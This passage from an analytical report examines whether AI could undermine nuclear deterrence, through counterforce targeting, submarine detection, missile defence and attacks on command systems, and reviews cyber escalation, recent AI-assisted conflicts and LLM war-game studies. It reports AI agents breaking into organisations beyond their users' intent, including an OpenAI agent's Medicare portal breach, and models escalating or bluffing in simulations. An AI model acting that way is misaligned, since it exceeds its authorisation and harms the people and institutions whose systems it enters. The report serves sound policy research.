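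A state could escape nuclear deterrence if it could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop nearly everything the enemy fired. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time, which takes thousands of steps by sensors, missiles, software and people. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 steps must all work. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds 37 per cent of the time, but if that reliability drops to 99.5 per cent, the attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Spare missiles and sensors would improve these odds, but planners would still have to know the reliability of each step very precisely, and they cannot rehearse the whole attack on a real enemy. AGI could simulate the attack, but only by making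 assumptions about what the enemy has hidden.

Planners can test some parts. A navy can follow a rival's submarines for months in peacetime and count how often it loses them. The rival may be saving its best decoys for a war, so the results could mislead, but a leader would have more evidence than Fearon's argument suggests.

The defender has many countermeasures, and most do not require AGI. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air and disconnect its nuclear computers from outside networks. It can choose where to send its missile trucks by flipping coins, which no AI could predict. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could move to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces.

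A state facing a perfect missile shield could use something other than missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon also suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025. This might preserve deterrence, but it would be dangerous, because a government that found a nuclear weapon hidden in one of its cities would probably think an attack had begun.

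Fearon admits he has no answer to the possibility that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force. He adds that nuclear weapons might then be fairly low on the list of problems.

### Kreps on the period before AGI

Sarah Kreps most fears the ambiguous period before AGI, which she compares to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI itself could make war less likely by helping leaders understand each other.

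In her account, AGI would mainly be a forecasting tool. It could trace the economic effects of sanctions, estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Governments and companies would each run their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and report results. If Washington and Beijing then got similar forecasts, they might at least agree on the likely effects of a given move.

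Kreps recognises that such a system could make false statements and that an open state might lose out to a secretive one. She assumes governments will be able to follow each other's progress through published test results and the scale of their computing. She also expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, in which case the dangerous period would be long even if states hurried.

Her proposal works best when both sides want to be understood. In a crisis, a government often gains by appearing more willing to fight than it is. It would therefore have a reason to feed false information to any forecasting system its rival relied on, and the forecast would then overstate the government's willingness to fight.

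### How many weapons an attack would leave

Fearon's conclusion depends on whether AI can make retaliatory forces vulnerable. Suppose an attacker can destroy each of 100 launchers with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. For an even chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.993 per launcher (0.993^100 ≈ 0.5), but smaller forces are much easier to eliminate.

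| Launchers | Chance that none survives if each is destroyed with probability 0.95 | Probability per launcher needed for an even chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| 300 | About 1 in 5 million | 99.8% |

These figures are reassuring for a large force only if the launchers fail independently. Suppose instead that all 100 launchers receive their orders over one communications link, and that the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of cutting it, which would prevent any retaliation. If the link survives, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.95, as before. The chance that none can retaliate is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 10.5 per cent. That is almost 18 times as high as before, but the average number of launchers able to fire has fallen only from 5 to 4.5, so looking at the average alone would obscure the added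 risk.

Separate communication links, different kinds of launcher and commanders who can act without new orders all reduce the danger that one shared weakness will disable a whole nuclear force. The attacker can have shared weaknesses too. If all its targeting depends on one program, and that program has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a new type of launcher for a lorry, the whole attack has at least a 10 per cent chance of failing.

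Strategists also disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that academics mostly think a state gains little by destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate it. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Even if AI could not fully disarm an enemy, it might reduce the expected retaliation from 300 warheads to five. That reduction might persuade a leader who believed a nuclear war was coming anyway to strike first.

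### Silos and mobile missiles

States protect land-based missiles by keeping them in hardened silos or moving them around. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was undermining both methods. According to Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, two American warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985, and today's more accurate missiles raise that to about 96 per cent.

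Greater accuracy also lets an attacker aim three or more warheads at one silo. This used to be impractical because one explosion could destroy the next warhead as it arrived. If two warheads have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and each succeeds or fails independently, then each has an 80 per cent chance and adding a third raises the total to 99.2 per cent. The chance of destroying all of 100 silos rises from under 2 per cent to about 45 per cent. The attacker would need 300 warheads, and the silos might be empty if the enemy launched on warning. The improvement in accuracy so far has come mostly from better guidance, with little help from AI.

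AI matters more for mobile missiles, because the attacker first has to find them. Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for launchers. It could learn to recognize the launchers from photographs of military parades.

If a missile truck can drive in any direction at 30 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 15 minutes reduces the area to a quarter, so the attacker might need many fewer warheads. But the defender can quadruple the area by doubling its trucks' speed. Roads and hills reduce these areas in practice.

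Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on 80,000 Hours with Winter-Levy, lists other equally simple countermeasures: netting over roads, dummy trucks, and moving at night or under cloud. Radar can see through cloud, but a research proposal published by The Stanton Foundation notes that one mode of space-based radar detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that an American radar system planned at the time could follow China's missiles continuously, but he did not think the missiles were certain to survive, because the United States had so many warheads to fire at them.

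AI can improve decoys as well as the search for launchers. RAND's Edward Geist argues that AI will be a "fog of war machine" that helps states deceive each other, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports. Press replies that AI is good at learning to find faint patterns in noise. Neither has shown which effect will be larger. But the attacker has the harder task, since it must identify more than 99 in 100 real launchers to have a good chance against a force of 100.

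All of this assumes that the trucks have left their bases. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep the trucks in garrison in peacetime. A surprise attack would therefore catch many of them at known locations, where the countermeasures they use on the road would not help.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks that carry missiles. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. An attacker would have to find every submarine at sea, follow each one and sink them all within minutes. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

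Several technologies might make submarines easier to detect. Radar satellites can detect the slight disturbances a moving submarine causes at the surface. UK Defence Journal describes quantum magnetometers that could in theory sense a steel hull from tens of kilometres away, and a technique that turns ordinary internet cables on the seabed into vibration sensors. Some equipment is already on sale. In 2025 the defence company Anduril presented Seabed Sentry, a network of small, fairly cheap sensors for the sea floor, according to The War Zone's *Submarine Surveillance System That’s Rapidly Deployable, Unpredictable Unveiled By Anduril* (2025). AI could combine the signals from all these sensors.

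Pimpale considers such a search affordable. A shorter article by Pimpale, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), proposes large constellations of radar satellites and of satellites that use lasers to search up to 200 metres below the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found. But the lasers work only in clear weather, and the radar detects only moving submarines. Most existing drones also have little endurance, and a drone that must regularly report its position may reveal itself to the submarine's defenders.

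Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the sensors used to hunt submarines can also protect them. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where a sensor network could warn them of approaching hunters. A submarine can also use decoys that play recordings of its sound. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

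A forecast like this depends on research continuing at about its present speed. In a thought experiment from an OpenAI paper, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where designers expected it to be when that submarine retired. Faster science would not by itself put sensors in the water, but a navy that discovered such a problem could not quickly replace a fleet it had designed to last for decades.

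### Missile defence

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose each of the 100 launchers in the example carries one warhead, and a missile shield stops 90 per cent of the warheads that survive the strike. The chance that no warhead gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to about 61 per cent. The same shield would let through about 20 of the 200 warheads from a single submarine. Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike therefore needs both a good shield and a way to find submarines.

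Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles, and it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one if the interceptors succeeded or failed independently. Firing at decoys would quickly use up the interceptors.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engine was still burning, before it released any decoys. The Trump administration wants to include them in its Golden Dome shield. But satellites circle the Earth, so most interceptors are out of reach when a missile takes off. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) sizes a space-based shield using the "absentee ratio", the ratio of all interceptors in the constellation to those within reach at a given moment. An essay on an online forum, *Superintelligence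 vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors affordable. Stopping one Hwasong-18 would take 1,600 of them, so 100,000 could stop about 60 fired together from one area. They would stop fewer modern missiles whose engines burn for less time. Interceptors of a different design might do better. They could also attack missiles later in flight, but they would then face decoys.

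Pimpale argues that one side can win by spending less on each interceptor than the other spends on each missile. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. But if a shield needs 1,600 interceptors for each extra missile fired from the same area, the defender spends $160 million to counter a $1 million missile.

Even the tenfold fall in cost is doubtful. At the two space companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove most of the cost of parts and manufacturing. Pimpale expects part prices to fall too, since they include a lot of research and testing, but building and launching the interceptors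 would still cost money.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. But the AI would have to learn the difference from data about enemy missile tests, and the enemy could alter those tests to mislead it. He also said Washington has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

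### Nuclear command and control

An attacker that cut off the people who give launch orders would not have to find every weapon. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, better accuracy and sensing have made nuclear command and control systems especially vulnerable. A state may have hundreds of missiles but far fewer command centres and large radars, many of which cannot move.

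The United States spreads the risk over more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and ground stations. In some countries, command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them, and AI would not change that. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that the American system needs better governance and more resilience across domains, as well as new equipment.

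Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker. Pimpale points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find flaws in software, as a sign of what AI might do. He doubts that an attacker could completely take over a launch-on-warning system, but thinks one could delay the warning or make officers distrust it. The attacker would need lasting, undetected access to a well-guarded network. It also could not test its malware on the real system, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack.

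Fearon adds that a cyberattack would disrupt communications only temporarily. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons before communications returned, so it would still need to know where they were. Cutting off the leaders might not even prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Perimeter system served a similar purpose. These arrangements allow retaliation even if the communications link in the arithmetic above is broken, but they also let people or machines launch nuclear weapons without a new decision by the government.

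### Whether countermeasures would come in time

Fearon answers the technical threats mainly by arguing that the threatened state would respond. But it may respond too slowly. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The United States never came close to being able to sink them all at once, but the Soviet Union took years to reduce its disadvantage.

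A government can see a rival launching thousands of satellites and has time to prepare, but it may not notice if the rival uses better AI to analyse data the rival already collects. The government could then keep using hiding places that no longer work. Sudden progress in AI might also outpace the more visible countermeasures, since netting and dummy trucks may take months to deploy and new submarines take many years. Even so, the rival's armed forces would need time to test the new AI and train people to use it, and their leaders would have to trust it enough to start a nuclear war.

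### False beliefs about a disarming strike

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders act on what they believe about AI, as Mueller points out. A leader who wrongly thinks AI has found all the enemy's weapons might attack, unless the leader's advisers accept Fearon's technical arguments.

Leaders seem more likely to wrongly fear a disarming strike than to wrongly believe that their own would succeed. A leader has to be almost certain that such a strike will work before launching it, but one who fears being attacked may act on a small suspicion. Uncertainty therefore restrains the would-be attacker but does little to calm the other side, which cannot test its own defences against a secret AI system either. Press notes that even people who doubt AI's power to find hidden weapons concede that the operators of nuclear forces will be less confident that those forces can survive.

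Fearon thinks that a planned attack is unlikely and that the greater danger is each side's fear of the other during a crisis. He recommends making nuclear forces more secure. That would help if leaders noticed the improvement and believed in it, but a government cannot easily prove that its submarines are safe without revealing how it hides them.

Mueller advises the country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies have much to gain from impressing investors. Foreign generals can hear a chief executive promise a technology that will transform warfare, even if the promise is meant for shareholders.

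### Limited use, accidents and smaller arsenals

Secure retaliatory forces do not prevent limited nuclear use. In Fearon's auction, a state that is losing a conventional war over something vital can raise its bid by exploding one or a few nuclear weapons. It may do this because it expects its remaining weapons to deter a full-scale reply.

The bidding can be dangerous even if nobody wants a nuclear war. Suppose two states each rate the harm of a nuclear war at 100, while one rates the harm of giving way in a crisis at 10 and the other at 3. The first will accept up to a 10 per cent risk of war to avoid giving way, and the second up to 3 per cent. The first state should therefore win, but the risk may reach 3 per cent before the second gives in. If that happened in each of twenty crises, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 46 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example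 shows how deterrence could work in almost every crisis and still eventually fail.

Some countermeasures also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions launchers that drive faster, submarines that communicate less and junior commanders with authority to fire. These measures could help a nuclear force survive an attack, but they also increase the chance of a crash, a missed order to stop or a launch the government did not want.

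Fearon's conclusion is weakest for small arsenals. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* judges that China's missile submarines would probably not survive a war. China has six, of which it keeps one at sea continuously, and all are about a hundred times noisier than American and Russian ones. American forces would probably confine them to waters near China, from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. China would then depend mainly on its land-based missiles, and an attacker that could track the mobile ones would have solved much of the problem of disarming China.

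North Korea is in a worse position. It is Fearon's best example of a weak state made safe by nuclear weapons, but also the country whose missiles American defences have the best chance of stopping. If AI gradually improves disarming strikes and missile defence, small arsenals like North Korea's will lose their deterrent value first. Their owners can build more weapons, as China is doing, but that would give a rival that intended to attack a reason to do so before they finished.

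## Whether cyber operations and AI-assisted attacks have led to wider war

Great powers have never fought a war over AI, so nobody can test the four views against one. But states have hacked each other for decades, and armed forces used AI in several conflicts in 2025 and 2026. These cases give some idea of how often the early steps of escalation lead to later ones.

### How states have answered cyberattacks

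Most victims of cyberattacks have not visibly retaliated. In *Avoiding Escalation in Cyberspace*, Valeriano and Maness report that 78 per cent of the cyber actions in their dataset drew no counterstrike. Seventeen (15 per cent) drew a cyber response, and only two of those cases escalated in severity. Seven (6 per cent) drew a conventional response. The percentages imply about 111 incidents. The paper does not describe the seven conventional responses, so it is unclear how many involved force.

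They attribute this restraint partly to self-interest, since a government with poorly protected networks has good reason not to start an exchange of cyberattacks. Governments also expect their rivals to spy on them.

A later version of the dataset contains 433 incidents. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, 61 per cent were espionage and 28 per cent were simple disruptions, which leaves about 48 of other kinds. A government that tolerates the theft of files might react differently to sabotage that wrecked its most important AI project, and the dataset has few cases from which to judge its response.

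Stuxnet is probably the closest precedent. This malware, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant around 2010. Iran did not respond with an armed attack, which gives some support to the hope behind MAIM that states can sabotage a project without starting a war. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers, and for some time it did not know why its centrifuges were failing. The sabotage also did not settle the dispute, and the United States bombed Natanz in 2025.

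States have sometimes used cyberattacks instead of force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike, and US Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computers instead. A month earlier, Israel had responded to hacking with force by bombing a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers worked, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire.

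### Experiments and war games

A cyberattack can do the same damage as a missile. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) list as an open debate whether the threshold for retaliation depends only on an attack's effects or also on the means used. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in 2019. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that they found the public less willing to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a kinetic one with the same effects.

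In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of a hypothetical case to see which ones affect people's answers. They found that Americans support answering a cyberattack with a cyberattack. Public opinion therefore seems to allow leaders to respond without force, but it could also encourage attackers, who may expect a mild response.

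Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders a way out of a crisis without using force. Political scientist Erica Lonergan told the Atlantic Council that experts long assumed cyber operations were dangerously escalatory, and that such research has only recently begun to change their minds.

These studies mostly concern conflicts well below the nuclear level, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game to study a nuclear crisis. Its 580 players worked in teams leading an imaginary nuclear-armed state. Some teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and some knew that their own was vulnerable. Fear about their own NC3 gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged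 them to delegate or automate launch decisions. Teams with access to the enemy's NC3 posed the greater danger, because they became overconfident and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

Healey and Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations relieve pressure in calm times by giving governments a nonlethal way to act, but that the risks can change quickly as relations worsen. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns American leaders not to count on cyber operations to calm a crisis over Taiwan, because nobody has experience using them in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

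### Intrusions by AI systems

AI now carries out much of the work in some cyber intrusions. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and alerted victims, and a congressional committee asked its chief executive to testify. China routinely denies such accusations. The affair did not escalate beyond ordinary espionage.

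AI companies' own agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have also broken into real organisations. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. Anthropic's agents have hacked other organisations' websites.

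The Australian government has published unusually detailed records of one such case. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff noticed the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Australia's signals intelligence agency then had to ask OpenAI what the company's agent had been doing. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

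Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. His government set up a taskforce, ordered a forensic investigation and began considering a law requiring companies to report such incidents. OpenAI apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. By then it had started monitoring its training runs in real time, and it reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

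Australia blamed OpenAI and not the US government. This was easy because the damage was minor, the two countries are allies and OpenAI had confessed.

### Whether anyone ordered the intrusion

A government that traces an intrusion to a company's AI may still not know whether anyone ordered it. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent broke into the network of an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Beijing might deny any involvement because the company had not told it about the incident, and then have to admit that the agent was Chinese. Beijing might truthfully call the intrusion an accident, but Washington would have little reason to believe it, since a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same.

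The agent's behaviour might not show whether it was sent to spy. An agent sent by a spy to look for files could take much the same steps as one trying too hard to finish a harmless task. The company's own records would be better evidence, but a rival government would have to get hold of them and trust that nobody had altered them. Even a report within 48 hours could come too late, since the invented war over Taiwan described earlier reached nuclear use in nine hours.

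If accidents become common, governments can more easily pass off intrusions they ordered as accidents. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude from survey experiments with US military cadets that when a state hides its role by using cyber operations or proxy groups, escalation becomes more likely but less intense. However, the cadets were responding to hypothetical attacks, and a government that feared for its nuclear command system might respond more forcefully.

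### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with more than 100 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia and launched from lorries. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps half of those. According to Ukraine's security service, pilots steered the drones remotely, and if a drone lost the signal, AI could keep it on its planned route. AI therefore made the attack more reliable, but secrecy and cheap drones mattered more.

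The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published policy allows a nuclear response to an attack on military sites that would undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The attack was also a case of entanglement, because the same bombers were firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to destroy them.

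Russia responded with more missiles and drones, much as it had before, and its negotiators met Ukraine's in Istanbul the day after the attack. Its leaders have not explained why they went no further. The attack left most of Russia's nuclear missiles, on land and in submarines, untouched, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If the United States had carried out the same attack, Russia would have had much more reason to fear that a disarming strike was coming. Russia's restraint in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how a great power would respond to such an attack by another.

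### Fighting between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to cooperate with a neutral investigation. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over four days, the two countries fought in the air, sent drones across the border and attacked each other's air bases.

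Indian officers later said that AI had helped them combine intelligence and locate targets, and both sides used drones with some ability to navigate on their own. There is no public evidence that AI advised either government on whether to escalate.

The fighting between India and Pakistan went beyond limited armed attack and approached general war. On 10 May India hit the Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls those weapons.

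The two sides agreed to a ceasefire the same day. Washington claimed credit, while India said the two armies had arranged it directly. Both governments could tell their people that they had won, and neither had sent an army across the border, so they gave up little by stopping. Fear of nuclear war probably contributed, but the diplomacy and the limited aims may have too, and it is impossible to tell from one crisis which mattered most.

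In the Kashmir crisis, India went to war over an attack by gunmen, although Pakistan denied that its state had ties to them. Similarly, a government that is angry enough may not wait for proof that an AI intrusion was deliberate before it retaliates.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the first strikes killed many senior officials, including Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir.

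*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven program combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven identified and ranked targets, and suggested which unit should attack each one and with what weapons. After an attack, it could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Claude had been part of the system since late 2024. Human officers were supposed to review every target.

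The White House says American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. They hit 1,000 on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* (2026). Planners could have chosen many of those first targets months earlier, so Maven's speed probably mattered more afterwards, when commanders had to find new targets while Iran moved or repaired what was left.

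On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. He calls AI's role unclear. A preliminary military assessment suggested that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely than a fault in new technology. Both could be true, because a program that relies on an old map will repeat the map's errors, and an officer reviewing hundreds of targets may miss them.

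The attack took the United States, Israel and Iran straight to general conventional war. Governments decided to go to war, and AI helped them carry out that decision. There was never much pressure to use nuclear weapons, because Iran had none and neither the United States nor Israel was in danger of defeat.

The fighting has eased but not stopped. A ceasefire signed on 17 June lasted little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). In November, after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump called the war "effectively over", but The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* describes intermittent strikes and almost daily attacks on tankers.

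In ABP Live's *US-Iran War*, former American ambassador Ian Kelly attributes the lull largely to politics. He says Trump's party needs the war to end, and Iran is waiting to see whether Congress will cut off the money. The lull may not last. According to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026), the Senate rejected a war-powers resolution 51 to 48 on 19 November, and Trump said he would "see what happens" after 1 January.

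### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and an explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment firms and a taxi service reported disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it did computing for the US military. AWS declined to comment.

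At the end of March, the Guards named 18 companies, including Nvidia, Google and Palantir, as targets for further attacks. They said American technology and AI companies played the main part in finding people for the United States and Israel to kill. The next day Iran struck the AWS site in Bahrain again, according to News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026). Iranian media also claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed AWS's Bahrain facility with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Neither the Oracle claim nor the July claim has been independently confirmed.

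The confirmed damage was serious enough that AWS said in September it could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had already moved their work elsewhere on the company's advice. The Emirates are considering underground and more widely dispersed sites for a planned AI data centre.

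Defenders of MAIM can point out that drones put large data centres out of action for months, though customers who kept copies elsewhere could carry on, as critics would expect. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, however, and the data centres were in small countries that hosted American bases. The United States was already bombing Iran, so it is hard to tell whether the attacks changed American behaviour. No great power has yet openly bombed another's AI project, which is the case that matters most for MAIM.

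The attacks suggest one way AI could make a war more total. When a company's computers serve both banks and military planners, an enemy has a military reason to attack them, and civilians lose services if it does. Great powers depend far more on such companies than Iran does, and have many more missiles to fire at them.

### How little the absence of nuclear use proves

None of these conflicts turned nuclear, but a short record cannot rule out a substantial risk. Suppose each crisis has the same chance p of leading to nuclear use, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no nuclear use in n crises is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5 per cent:

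(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

| Crises without nuclear use | Upper bound on the chance per crisis | Chance of at least one nuclear use in the next ten crises, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

The true risk could be far below these bounds. But even after 30 crises without nuclear use, the chance of nuclear use in at least one of the next ten could be more than 50%.

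Thirty is also a generous count. Only one of the conflicts above, between India and Pakistan, was fought between nuclear-armed states, and AI played a small part in it. With a single crisis, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95 per cent, so the record of AI-era crises between nuclear powers is almost no evidence about the risk of escalation. Including Cold War crises would raise the count, but leaders then had more time to decide and no AI to advise them.

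The cyber record is longer but has a similar weakness. Even if none of the roughly 48 incidents that were neither espionage nor simple disruption had led to war, the chance per incident could still be as high as 6 per cent. The count also includes only publicly known incidents. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) notes that researchers rarely use transparent rules to measure escalation, and often count incidents or rate their severity instead.

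There is even less evidence on cyberattacks against nuclear systems. Schneider (2026) argues that much of the writing on them rests on unfounded guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. In the Texas National Security Review interview *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she proposes learning from the much larger body of data on cyber operations in conventional conflicts. That is better than drawing analogies with Pearl Harbor, but leaders who ignored a hacked bank or power company might not react as calmly to an intruder in the system that carries their launch orders.

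## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Real nuclear crises are too rare to show how AI would advise a government during one. Researchers therefore put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into simulated crises and record their choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model could still write the assessment or draw up the options those people see.

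Jensen and colleagues describe two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario changed the models' answers.

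Three studies from 2026 all included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but their results seem to contradict one another. The model chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers about a crisis in one study, and at least 93 per cent of the time in another.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries are invented but loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has far more nuclear warheads, and the other a much larger army.

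On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose its real one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne adapted their 30 options from Kahn's escalation ladder. The options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 for scoring. The side that chose the option with the higher value normally gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game.

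Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace its choice with an option one to three rungs higher, depending on how likely the model had rated a miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games.

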